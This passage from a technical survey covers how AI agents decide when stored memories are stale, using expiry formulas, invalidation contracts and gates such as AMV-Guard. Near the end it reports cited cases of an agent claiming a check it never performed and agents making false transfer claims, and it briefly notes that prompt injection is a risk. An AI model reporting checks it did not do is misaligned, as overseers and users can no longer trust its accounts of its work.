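Let *λ* be the rate at which a kind of fact changes, measured in changes per day. Divide a period of *t* days into *n* short steps. If the chance of a change is the same in every step, the fact survives one step with probability 1 − *λt*/*n* and all of them with probability (1 − *λt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−*λt*). If the fact never changes back, the chance that it is stale at age *t* is therefore

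1 − e^(−*λt*)

Suppose the designer will accept a chance *ε* that the fact is stale. Setting the expression equal to *ε* and solving for *t* gives the expiry time:

*t* = −ln(1 − *ε*) / *λ*

The half-life, the time in which half of all such facts change, is often easier to picture than a rate. It equals ln 2 / *λ*. With a tolerance of 5%, the expiry time is always about 7.4% of the half-life.

| Half-life | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
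|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 hours | 2.2 days | 9.7 days |
| 1 year | 5.3 days | 27 days | 118 days |
| 4 years | 21 days | 108 days | 470 days |

If half of all users move within four years, an assistant that tolerates a 5% risk of a stale home address should recheck it after about 108 days. The risk reaches 5% only at the moment of expiry, so if the agent uses the address evenly throughout the period, the average risk is about 2.5%. A designer who wants the average to be 5% can wait about twice as long. The right tolerance also depends on the stakes, so one fact may need different limits for different actions.

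The formula overstates the risk for facts that can change back, such as the cartridge's price, which may return to $38 after a sale. The formula fits a phone number better, because a number that has passed to a stranger is unlikely to return to the same friend.

A constant rate is also a poor model for facts with a known end. A one-year discount is unlikely to end in its second month and certain to end after its twelfth. The software should use the end date instead. The memory system in *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) does this for appointments and deadlines. A deadline ranks higher in search results as it approaches and expires once it has passed.

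### Where the rate comes from

Most of the rates in current memory systems are their designers' guesses. For example, *Springdrift* (2026), software for running long-lived agents, halves its confidence in each stored fact every 30 days by default, so confidence in the developer's date of birth falls as fast as confidence in the price of a cartridge. *Caching for the Future* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how long each memory will stay useful. If the model fails to answer, the software looks for keywords: "today" gives two hours, "meeting" gives 24 hours and "how to" gives ten days. Everything else, including the developer's address, the cartridge's price and the port number, would get about 45 days.

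Mullick and Tüzün sort personal facts into eleven categories, with half-lives from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity, which includes a person's employer. They use these half-lives to set how quickly an older fact drops in the search results, not to describe how often people change jobs. If the 19-day half-life were used to set an expiry time with a 5% tolerance, the assistant would ask users where they work every day and a half. For ten of the eleven categories, making the decay rate four times higher or lower left the retrieved facts at least 95% the same. The same change would make an expiry time four times shorter or longer, so a designer can't use half-lives from a search ranking to set expiry times.

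An agent can estimate a fact's rate of change from its own checks. Suppose it looks up the cartridge's price once a week for 20 weeks and finds a different price 8 times. Dividing 8 by 20 gives 0.4 changes a week, which is too low because two changes in the same week count as one. If the price changes at a constant rate of *λ* times a week, a weekly check finds a change with probability 1 − e^(−*λ*), so a better estimate is −ln(1 − 8/20), or about 0.51 changes a week. If the agent tolerates a 5% chance that the stored price is out of date, the price expires after about 17 hours.

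This works for prices because they change often. If the developer hasn't moved in two years, the data are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from zero to 1.5 moves a year. An assistant can't learn a useful rate for home addresses from one person. It needs data on many people and must assume that this user resembles them.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, shows that an average rate of change can badly mispredict how many entries will change. Bharti compared 120 snapshots, taken over 89 days, of the official MCP registry, a public list of tool servers that grew from about 3,500 entries to 19,000 during the study. On a typical day, 1.5% of entries changed. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, 35.8% would have changed within 30 days. Only 11.9% did, because the same few entries kept changing. Three quarters of the entries never changed,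 while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes.

No single expiry time suits such a list. With a 5% tolerance, the average daily rate of change gives an expiry time of about three and a half days. The 5% of entries that changed most often did so roughly ten times each, so they would need an expiry time of less than half a day. Most of the rest needed no recheck during the study. Fixed half-lives have the same weakness and have also failed in simulation.

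An entry's age and history help somewhat in predicting whether it will change. In a group of servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Among entries present from the start, 31.2% of those that changed in the first half of the study changed again in the second, compared with 4.4% of the others. But few entries have a useful history. After 44 days, only 5% of servers had changed their short description, and the history of the other 95% gave no way to rank them.

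If a server provides no lifetime for a page, HTTP lets the browser assume one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that last changed 100 days ago stays fresh for ten days, and one that changed yesterday for about two and a half hours. As a rough justification, if very slow and very fast rates of change seem equally plausible beforehand, on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a change within that extra 10% is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. An agent could do the same by lengthening a fact's expiry time after each recheck that finds no change. It shouldn't do so for the one-year discount, which becomes more likely to end as it gets older.

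If facts change *k* times as fast as the designer assumed, the chance that one is stale at its expiry time is 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. With a tolerance *ε* of 5%, that chance rises to 18.5% if the assumed rate is four times too low. If the assumed rate is four times too high, the chance falls to 1.3%, but the agent makes four times as many checks. For a price on a web page, the extra checks take almost no effort, so it makes sense to overestimate the rate.

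Bharti also compared an expiry time with a version stamp. In Bharti's security scanner, a language model judges each server's description once and saves the verdict with a hash of the text, a short code that in practice changes with any edit. Of 18,543 saved verdicts, 747 applied to text that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of those had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates alone would have missed 98% of them.

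About half of the 747 verdicts were outdated from the start, because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. A system that counted age from the day of the verdict would have treated them as new. This is why HTTP counts the time a page spends in other caches as part of its age.

Bharti recommends rejudging a description whenever its hash changes, which would take about 39 judgments a day across the whole registry. Because this depends on the software detecting each change, Bharti also recommends a regular sweep of every entry, which would take about 2,700 judgments a day if done weekly. The scanner already downloads the registry every few hours, so the hash reduces the number of model judgments but not the number of downloads. Hashing the full entry instead of the description would trigger many needless judgments, because 11.9% of full entries changed within 30 days, compared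 with only 3.3% of descriptions.

These figures describe short public blurbs of up to 100 characters. A tool's behavior can change while its blurb stays the same, and Bharti didn't measure such changes. The scanner results come from one system, whose data Bharti hasn't released.

### Checking a fact against the lines it came from

GitHub Copilot makes a similar check without a version stamp. As GitHub (2026) explains in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, the agent saves each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it. Before using the fact, it reads those lines in the version of the code it is working on. If the lines contradict the fact, the prompt encourages the agent to save a corrected version. If they support it, the agent can save the fact again to renew its date.

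GitHub tested this by planting false facts whose citations led to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents noticed and corrected the false facts in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. In the experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent corrected the outdated instruction file. GitHub's agents were explicitly asked to correct the record, which may explain much of the difference.

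In a trial with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. That supports the memory system as a whole, but doesn't show how much the citation check contributed.

The planted facts were also easier to catch than some real ones. Suppose the assistant's note about port 8000 cites a line in a configuration file. After a migration, the service may read a new file while the old one remains unchanged. The citation would then check out even though the fact is stale.

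Copilot also has a time limit. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot deletes a fact that has gone unused for 28 days, and successful validation and use can reset the timer. This keeps the store small, but recent use is a poor guide to whether a fact is true. Copilot would delete a correct note about a backup server that the agent contacts twice a year, when rechecking the note would have been enough.

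### One promotional code under an invalidation contract

Copilot has to check for itself whether a source still supports a fact. A server could make this easier by sending the information needed for the check with each response. In *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, Wu and Canedo (2026) designed and tested such a scheme for APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another.

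Suppose an agent sends a billing request for a plan that requires a promotional code. The agent doesn't know the code, so the server rejects the request and suggests adding SUMMERSALE25. The agent retries with the code, succeeds and saves the fix. Later requests work on the first try until the company replaces the code with WINTERLAUNCH26.

Under the contract, the server adds four kinds of information to its responses:

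- A cacheability hint tells the agent whether to keep the fix. The code comes from a table on the server, so the agent should keep it. It can work out a rounding correction from the request itself, so it should recompute that each time.
- A version stamp identifies the current state of each table. The agent saves the stamp with the fix, and a different stamp in a later response tells it that the table has changed.
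- A dependency list names every table behind a fix. A promotional code must also appear in a table of codes that the plan may redeem, so a change to either table can make the fix wrong.
- A rules fingerprint is a hash of the rules that link the tables. It changes if the company adds or removes a rule, even when the data in the tables stay the same.

When the company replaces the code, the table's version changes. The simplest agent discards every fix that came from the table. A more careful agent also uses a list of the changed rows, so it discards only the fix for this plan and gives the others the new version stamp.

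In either case, the first billing request after the change still contains SUMMERSALE25, because the agent learns about the new version from the response. That is harmless here, since the server rejects the old code. But learning from the response would not help the payment assistant in Ren and Zhang's experiment, whose first transfer after the change went to a stranger. Before an action like that, the agent has to ask for the current version, as a browser does with a conditional request.

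Wu and Canedo ran about 9,400 episodes with seven models on two invented APIs, one for billing and one for recipes. In the main test, each run had 36 episodes, and the promotional code changed after the eleventh. The table shows how often the agent's first attempt succeeded on billing requests that needed the code, excluding the unavoidable failure just after the change.

| Model | Memory without invalidation | Discard the whole table | Discard the changed row |
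|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9% | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.6% | 63.0% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.7% | 7.4% | 3.7% |

Wu and Canedo attribute gains of 56 to 67 points on three models to discarding by row. Most of that gain came from using any form of invalidation. Discarding the whole table did equally well for two of the models and nearly as well for the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

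Discarding by row helped with requests that the change shouldn't have affected. After the 23rd episode, the server gave a table of payment tokens a new version, although the agent's saved fix was still correct. Agents that discarded whole tables lost the fix, and on four models they then got none of the later requests of that kind right on the first attempt, compared with 66.7% for agents that discarded by row. Discarding by table usually removed four fixes per run when only one was wrong. Discarding by row removed exactly the right one on every model, but partly by definition, because the researchers counted the row the server had named as the right one to remove.

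### A correct fix that the model doesn't use

Wu and Canedo describe the benefit of memory as a product:

savings = validity × compliance

Validity is the share of saved fixes that are still correct, and it depends on the server's information. Compliance is the share of correct fixes that the model applies on its first attempt. If either is zero, the memory provides no benefit.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows why the distinction is useful. Its software discarded exactly the fixes it should have, yet the model rarely added the promotional code. It did swap a payment token as often as the other Claude models, and in the recipe API it applied over half of the fixes that replaced an ingredient. Wu and Canedo conclude that the model tends not to add a field that the original request didn't contain. Compared with having no memory, row-level invalidation reduced token use by 32.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but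 only 8.7% for Sonnet 5. Wu and Canedo recommend trying a few fixes that are known to be correct before building a memory system around a particular model.

The reluctance may be reasonable, because text from a server that tells an agent to add something to a payment request looks a lot like prompt injection. Wu and Canedo's software instructs the model to copy the server's fix word for word, and they point out that high compliance could equally mean the model is credulous. The tests used only honest servers. A dishonest one could keep an old fix in use forever by never changing its version stamp, or wipe out the savings by changing the stamp every time.

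The experiment doesn't separate the two factors as clearly as the equation does. An agent without invalidation can fail on its first attempt because the saved code is out of date or because the model ignored it, and the compliance score includes both kinds of failure. Invalidation also came with an unexplained drop in accuracy in a control test with no updates on the server. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 100% of these requests right with plain memory, 54.5% when the software could discard tables and 81.8% when it could discard rows.

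The contract made responses about 15% longer, and the list of table versions accounted for nearly all of the increase. On four of the seven models, memory with row-level invalidation still used 29% to 33% fewer tokens than no memory.

The server sends dependency lists only with errors, so the better the saved fixes work, the fewer errors the agent sees and the less it learns about what those fixes depend on. The rules fingerprint comes with every response, but it doesn't identify the affected fix. Agents that discarded everything when the fingerprint changed used 14% more tokens than agents that waited for an error. Using the fingerprint to detect changes and the lists to choose what to discard gave the same early warning with almost no extra tokens.

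Wu and Canedo left out expiry times because a server that sends version stamps with every response makes them unnecessary. That is reasonable for an API that the agent calls all day. But an agent that hasn't contacted a server for six months has received no stamps in that time, and the age of its last stamp is a good reason to request a new one.

### Where the analogy fails

Every page in a web cache has an origin server that can confirm the current version. Many memories have no such source. For example, no database can confirm that the developer still prefers short summaries. The old message shows only that they said so at the time. Such a preference can change without any event a program could observe, so no program can stamp the change or send a notice about it.

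The assistant can ask the developer, but a question is far more of a burden than a conditional request. Suppose the store holds 40 facts that only the developer can confirm, each with a half-life of four years. With a 5% tolerance, each fact expires after 108 days, so the assistant would ask about 135 questions a year, or one every three days, which few people would put up with. The assistant can avoid many of these questions by treating ordinary conversation as confirmation. When the developer mentions that a parcel arrived at Birch Road, the software can reset the age of that address.

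A web cache also finds each page by its address, so it can discard the right copy, but an agent may store the same fact in several wordings: "lives at 14 Alder Street", "home is in Seattle" and "ship to the Alder place". In *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration*, Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues (2025) deal with this in a system that remembers which specialised agent handled each kind of question. When an agent's knowledge changes, the software computes an embedding of the changed topic and deletes every saved entry whose similarity to it is above a chosen cut-off. They note that a cut-off of 0.95 can leave outdated entries, while 0.7 can delete valid ones.

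Trombino and colleagues suggest a high cut-off for law and medicine, where precision matters. That is debatable, since it leaves more outdated entries in the fields where they could do the most harm. Yadav's comparison of restatements and contradictions also suggests that no cut-off would work well. Software that keeps the source of each record can find every wording that came from the same page or file without measuring similarity. It can't do this for the three versions of the address if the developer mentioned them in three separate conversations.

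Finally, discarding a cached page is usually enough, but an agent may already have used a fact to reach other conclusions. In the HTTP standard, Fielding and colleagues warn that when a browser keeps a processed version of a page instead of the original, updating the information attached to it can cause inconsistent behaviour and security problems. Agents routinely save processed versions, as summaries, plans and decisions. In Ganguly's prototype, invalidating everything that depended on a corrected record took about a millisecond. But without recorded links between facts and the conclusions drawn from them, the assistant can fetch today's cartridge price and still recommend an annual supplies budget based on the old price of $38 each.

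## Deciding whether to recheck a memory before an action

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that nobody can tell from a memory alone whether it needs a recheck. In their example, an assistant has two parcels to send to the same stored address, one containing routine printed papers and the other a valuable item. The user gave the address sixty days ago, nothing in the store contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. An expiry time would give the same result for both parcels because the address is equally old. But the user can reprint lost papers, whereas losing the valuable item would be much worse than the bother of confirming the address.

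They separate the memories a search finds from the ones worth checking. A memory is relevant if it relates to the task. A relevant memory is action-supporting if it backs up one of the action's premises, and an action-supporting memory is critical if an error in it would materially change the loss from taking the action. For the valuable parcel, a search might return the address, the developer's usual courier and a note about a delivery last month. The note is only relevant, because the old delivery has no bearing on the new order. The courier is action-supporting but not critical, because the parcel will still arrive if the developer now prefers another one. Only the address is critical, and for the papers perhaps no memory is.

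### Why a check must be able to change the decision

It seems natural to score a check by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action. This score can never be positive. Let *b*(*z*) be the agent's probability that the world is in state *z*, and *L*(*a*, *z*) the loss from action *a* in that state. The expected loss before the check is the sum of *b*(*z*)*L*(*a*, *z*) over all states. A check returns result *o* with probability Pr(*o* | *z*), so the expected loss after it, averaged over the possible results, is

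Σ_z *b*(*z*) *L*(*a*, *z*) Σ_o Pr(*o* | *z*) = Σ_z *b*(*z*) *L*(*a*, *z*)

The two sides are equal because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 in every state. A reassuring result lowers the estimated risk and an alarming one raises it, and if the agent will act either way, these changes cancel out exactly. The score is therefore zero minus the penalty for checking, so an agent that checked only when the score was positive would never check.

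A check is useful because the agent can decide not to act if the result is alarming. The check's value is how much it is expected to improve the decision, an idea that Wang and colleagues take from Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

### Proceed, check or abstain

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is stale, as there would be after about 220 days if addresses have a half-life of four years. A check costs $1 in effort and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the address is current. Abstaining costs $10 because the parcel is late. Let *θ* be the loss in dollars from sending the parcel to a stale address.

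1. Proceeding without a check has an expected loss of 0.1*θ*.
2. The check confirms the address if the address is current and the check is right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or if the address is stale and the check is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The chance of a confirmation is therefore 0.82, and the chance of a warning is 0.18.
3. After a confirmation, the chance that the address is stale falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. After a warning, it rises to 0.09/0.18, or 50%.
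4. If the assistant sends the parcel after a confirmation and abstains after a warning, the expected total is 1 + 0.82 × (*θ*/82) + 0.18 × 10, which equals 2.8 + 0.01*θ*.
5. Checking is better than proceeding when 2.8 + 0.01*θ* is less than 0.1*θ*, so when *θ* is above about 31. It is better than abstaining when 2.8 + 0.01*θ* is less than 10, so when *θ* is below 720.

| Loss if the address is stale | Proceed | Check first | Abstain | Best choice |
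|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $2.50 | $3.05 | $10 | Proceed |
| $400 | $40 | $6.80 | $10 | Check first |
| $800 | $80 | $10.80 | $10 | Abstain |

For losses below $20, the check would be worthless even if it were free, because the assistant should send the parcel even after a warning. Above $820, it is also worthless, because even after a confirmation, a 1.2% chance of such a loss costs more than abstaining. Wang and colleagues prove that every imperfect check has an upper limit of this kind. An agent therefore needs to be able to abstain before it has run out of checks.

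The upper limit depends heavily on the quality of the checks. If the assistant could add a second $1 check whose errors were independent of the first's, and sent the parcel only after two confirmations, the expected total would be 4.52 + 0.001*θ*. Checking would then be better than abstaining for losses up to $5,480. Looking at the same outdated page twice wouldn't raise the limit, because the page would be wrong both times.

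With a perfectly reliable check, such as a clear answer from the developer, there is no upper limit in this example. The lower limit also gives each action its own expiry time. A perfect check is worthwhile when *p*, the chance that the fact is stale, is above *c*/(*θ* − *κ*), where *c* is the cost of the check, *θ* the possible loss and *κ* the cost of abstaining. For an address with a four-year half-life, *p* passes this limit after about 145 days if the possible loss is $25, but after only five days if it is $400.

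### AMV-Guard

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a gate between the part of an agent that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. It examines only actions that change something or have outside effects, and handles each in four steps:

1. It extracts the action's premises. A language model proposes them, and a set of rules adds requirements from the tool's public description, such as a mobile connection for sending a message. Each of the model's proposals must refer to a stored record, an available check or the target of the action.
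2. It estimates the chance that each supporting memory is wrong. A small statistical model, fitted to earlier cases, combines the memory's age and source, the number of records that support or contradict it, and the recorded confidence.
3. It chooses a check. For each one it can afford, the software compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding after the check, plus the check's cost. It runs the check with the largest gain. If no single check helps, it looks for two that would help together.
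4. It updates its estimates and repeats the third step until no check is worthwhile. It then proceeds if the expected loss is acceptable and the chance of serious harm is at most 5%, and otherwise abstains. If a required premise is at least 95% likely to be false, it returns the evidence to the agent, which can propose a different action.

The second step is essential. When Wang and colleagues replaced the calibrated estimates with raw confidence, the gate ran no checks and approved 99% of actions, about two thirds of which were harmful. The search for pairs in the third step also mattered. In development tests, removing it cut the share of safe actions that the gate approved from 100% to 17%.

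The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for messages, contacts and device settings. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, stored facts in one session. The researchers then changed some of the underlying data, and the agent worked from memory until it proposed an action. They ran 640 test cases three times each. The static policy in the table has the same information as AMV-Guard but chooses its checks in advance and doesn't revise them after each result.

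| Policy on ToolSandbox | Harmful actions approved | Average checking cost | Cases where an approved action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Static policy | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard used 33.9% fewer resources for checking than the static policy. Two thirds of the proposed actions were unsafe, which helps explain why an action went ahead in only 44.17% of cases. The gate approved every safe proposal, and its other approvals were for revised proposals. In 31.8% of cases the agent finished without needing an action after it got new evidence, and in 24.0% the gate abstained.

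The always-verify baseline is weaker than its name suggests because it runs the available checks within its budget but then generally goes ahead without weighing the remaining risk. The static policy ran slightly fewer checks and approved nothing harmful, so the safety came mainly from how the gate used the results, and choosing checks one at a time mainly saved money.

The zero also counts only harm that the gate could have prevented. Across all episodes, 7.0% still ended in harm, mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or planned badly before any memory was involved. The gate also saved checks with two other models, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the agent completed fewer tasks with the gate (70.2%) than with the static policy (74.8%) or no gate (77.2%).

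The results were weaker on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, where Wang and colleagues ran 100 tasks with both accurate and stale memories:

| Policy on AppWorld | Harmful actions approved | Average checking cost | Cases where an approved action went ahead | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 19.0% | 0 | 100% | 35.5% |
| Always verify | 6.3% | 5.60 | 37.4% | 11.0% |
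| Static policy | 8.4% | 2.66 | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 57.4% | 28.0% |

AMV-Guard again needed fewer checks than the static policy, but it approved some harmful actions and rejected nearly 30% of the safe ones. With only 100 tasks, the small differences between these two policies could be chance. This version also used one combined check for all the premises of an action, so it tested the stopping rule but not the extraction of premises. A separate test suggests that extraction is a weak point. On unfamiliar kinds of data, the extractor found 92% of the critical premises, and the gate, which can't check premises the extractor misses, approved harmful actions in 15% of cases.

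The designer also has to assign a loss to each kind of harm. In a test that varied only the size of the loss, AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. It approved no harmful actions at the high level but 64% at the medium level, the same as a version that ignored the size of the loss. If the designer sets the losses too low, the gate will allow serious errors even when it works as intended.

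### SafeCommit and the worst remaining possibility

*SafeCommit* keeps a list of the states of the world that fit the evidence and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them, so it doesn't need a numerical estimate of how bad each harm would be. For the agent that deletes temporary files and reports by email, the list has three entries: both memories are right, the folder has changed, or the recipient has changed. Neither action is safe in all three cases. Looking up who owns the folder can rule out a changed folder and so allow the deletion. Like AMV-Guard, SafeCommit chooses checks by what they allow the agent to do, so it picks this lookup over a general question such as "are you sure?"

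The software scores how badly each possible state fits the evidence and keeps a list of those that score no higher than a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using past cases where the truth is known, so that the true state stays on the list with probability at least 1 − *α*. If an approved action is safe in every state on the list, it can be unsafe only when the true state is missing, which happens with probability at most *α*. The true state may also be missing because the software never included it among the states it scored. If the probability of that is *β*, the probability that the action is unsafe is at most *α* + *β*.

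In a simulation with *α* set to 5%, an agent that acted on the most plausible state chose an unsafe action in 41.2% of cases. *SafeCommit* reduced this to 2.6% and completed 97.4% of tasks, with an average of 0.55 checks. Without checks, *SafeCommit* was just as safe but refused to act in 52.8% of cases. When the researchers left the true state off the initial list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

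This simulation used no language model. The checks were always right, each case had at most six possible states, and the researchers specified which actions were safe in each. A real agent would have to list the dangerous possibilities itself, and *β* could be large. The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time. An agent that made 20 independent decisions, each with the full 5% risk, would have a 64% chance of taking at least one unsafe action.

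For the two parcels, *SafeCommit*'s basic rule is less flexible than AMV-Guard. If sending something to an old address counts as unsafe, the software requires the same evidence for the papers as for the valuable item. A designer could set a different *α* for each kind of action, but would then still have to judge the stakes. The stricter rule makes more sense for actions such as disclosing a password, where the harm can't sensibly be given a number.

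### What counts as a check

Yin and Du (2026) explain in *GLOVE* that a model generally can't check a memory by thinking about it again, because a stale memory can agree with everything else in the store and disagree only with the world. If the developer has moved without saying so, all the records that mention Alder Street will still agree with one another.

A model's stated confidence has the same limitation. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had small open models propose changes to simulated computer systems whose real state might differ from what the models had read. The models' confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of the proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better. This is unsurprising, since nothing the models had read showed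 that the state had changed.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested whether an agent's confidence in its beliefs is a good guide to which ones to check. Their agent, running on GPT-4o mini, could use a step to look up the true value of one of its beliefs. On tasks with moving objects and changing routes, 30.3% of its beliefs were correct at the end when it checked the ones it was least sure of, compared with 30.7% when it checked at regular intervals. On tasks with chains of tools, removing confidence from a broader scoring rule raised the share of correct beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai point out that correcting more beliefs isn't always better, because every check uses a step that the agent could have used for the task.

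New outside evidence works much better, provided the agent reads it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent inherits a note that forbids reusing a discount, but a newer record in the archive has withdrawn the ban. The experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When the agent chose to fetch the newer record, its decision followed that record in all 32 cases in one run and all 37 in another. When it didn't fetch the record, its decision matched the record in only 2 of 118 cases and 1 of 113. Agents that were given the record without choosing it followed it in 145 of 150 cases, so the result can't be explained by more careful agents being more likely to fetch it. However, with only two requests for six notes, the agents usually checked other notes.

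Yin and Du's system gets its evidence from the results of the agent's own actions. If an action repeatedly produces a result that is unlikely given the agent's memory, the system retries the action several times and replaces the old record with what it observes. If it can't repeat the action, it stops using the record and waits for more evidence. This suits a robot whose usual route is blocked, but not an agent paying a stranger, because the first payment does the harm. Sun and Zhang's filter avoided this problem because the agent could see the current grid before it moved.

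An agent may also report a check that never happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to confirm a travel booking. It skipped capturing the page, said it could see the reservation details, and then created two real calendar events from them. A gate should therefore count a check only if its own software received the result from a tool.

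Even a real lookup can fail to check the fact in question. In a simulated marketplace, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents had looked at the inventory just before 51.4% of their false claims about product transfers, but just before only 15.9% of the true ones. The inventory shows current stock, not whether a particular transfer took place. Likewise, address-validation software can't show who lives at Alder Street, so a successful validation would leave the chance that the address is stale at 10%.

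### When the source is wrong

In the parcel example, the check was right 90% of the time and was worthwhile for losses of $31–$720. If it were right only 70% of the time, it would be worthwhile only for losses of about $63–$187. Designers who overestimate a source's reliability will therefore let the agent take risks it should decline.

A second check helps little if it relies on the same source as the first. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave agents tool results in a clear version and a misleading one that left out important qualifications. In all but one group of tests, agents made far more unsupported claims with the misleading version. Other models that checked the answers against the same misleading output often accepted them, but mostly reversed their judgment when they saw the clear version.

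### When the fact changes after the check

A fact can also change between the check and the action, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Language models are especially prone to it because, as *CoAgent* (2026) notes, a value the model has read stays in its prompt after the real value changes. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated office, travel and banking tasks and found 56 in which something the agent read could change before it acted. Combining the check and the action in one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the tasks they timed, because the model no longer had to reason between the two steps.

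Browsers handle an agent's clicks like any others and, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), give it no way to combine a check and an action in a single step. On most websites, the next best option is to look again immediately before clicking. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a small model does this continuously, watching the screen while the main model reasons and cancelling a click if its target has disappeared. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, a large model's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. The system also decides when a page has finished loading, so cancelled clicks may account for only part of the gain.

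Databases offer a stronger solution, which Zheng and colleagues tested on 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting access. In every test, they deliberately had another program change the data after the agent's software checked it but before it wrote. Under these conditions, checking and then writing was unsafe in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as writing with no check. When changes arrived at random instead, a check just before the write removed nearly all the danger. In one busy setting, it reduced the share of unsafe writes from 66.0% to zero.

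To close the gap completely, the database has to test a condition as part of the write itself. It could test whether the record's version stamp is unchanged. In the forced test, this prevented every unsafe write but also blocked 80% of the harmless changes. It could instead test the facts that matter, such as "approve this only if validation has passed", which prevented every unsafe write and blocked no harmless changes. This works only if the listed conditions cover the danger. In five further scenarios they did not, as when another job had just started using a file that the agent was about to delete, and the unsafe write went through every time.

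The agent's software, rather than the model, should also keep the version stamp. When models supplied the stamp, they sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

The information an agent receives when its action is blocked affects what it does next. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), the software returns the file's current content and the changes since the agent last read it, so that the agent can plan again. Zheng and colleagues found that agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. When the message named the failed condition and gave its current value, they retried in 1.6% of cases.

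The assistant can use the same approach outside a database if the other party cooperates. It can order the cartridge with a maximum price of $40, so that a last-second increase above that cancels the order. The valuable parcel will be in transit for days after any check of the address, but a courier that hands it over only to the named recipient checks the address again on delivery.

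## Spreading a limited number of rechecks over many memories

An assistant that has run for months may hold hundreds of stored facts. Each recheck takes a step, a paid request to another service, or some of the developer's patience, which the assistant could have used for its work. Wang and colleagues' rule for proceeding, checking or abstaining applies to a single decision, such as what to do about an address before sending a parcel. It doesn't determine which ten of three hundred facts to recheck this week.

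An agent still needs these checks even if it keeps better notes. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) had short programs carry out simulated tasks in which hidden values changed at random. They found an exact upper limit on success that better tracking of known values couldn't raise.

### Why the fastest-changing facts shouldn't get the most checks

Search engines had this problem in the 1990s. They work from copies of web pages, and a crawler program has to revisit each page to find out whether it has changed. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) studied how a crawler should divide a fixed number of visits among pages. They measured freshness, the share of copies that match the live page, averaged over time.

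Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when pages change at different rates, visiting them all equally often gives higher freshness than visiting each in proportion to how often it changes.

They explain why with two pages. The fast page changes nine times a day, once at an unknown moment in each ninth of the day. The slow page changes once a day, also at an unknown moment. Suppose the crawler can make only one visit a day:

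- If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a 1/2 chance that the page has already changed. The new copy then stays correct for the remaining half of the day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day.
- If it visits the fast page in the middle of one of the ninths, there is again a 1/2 chance that the page has already changed. But the new copy stays correct for only 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/36 of a day.

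The visit to the slow page is worth nine times as much. With ten visits a day, the crawler can cover both pages:

| Policy | Visits to fast page | Visits to slow page | Expected gain, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9 | 1 | 9/36 + 1/4 = 0.500 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 5/36 + 5/12 = 0.556 |
| Best | 7 | 3 | 7/36 + 3/8 = 0.569 |

Each visit to the fast page adds 1/36 of a day, while each extra visit to the slow page adds less than the one before. The third slow-page visit adds 1/24 of a day, more than 1/36, but a fourth would add only 1/40.

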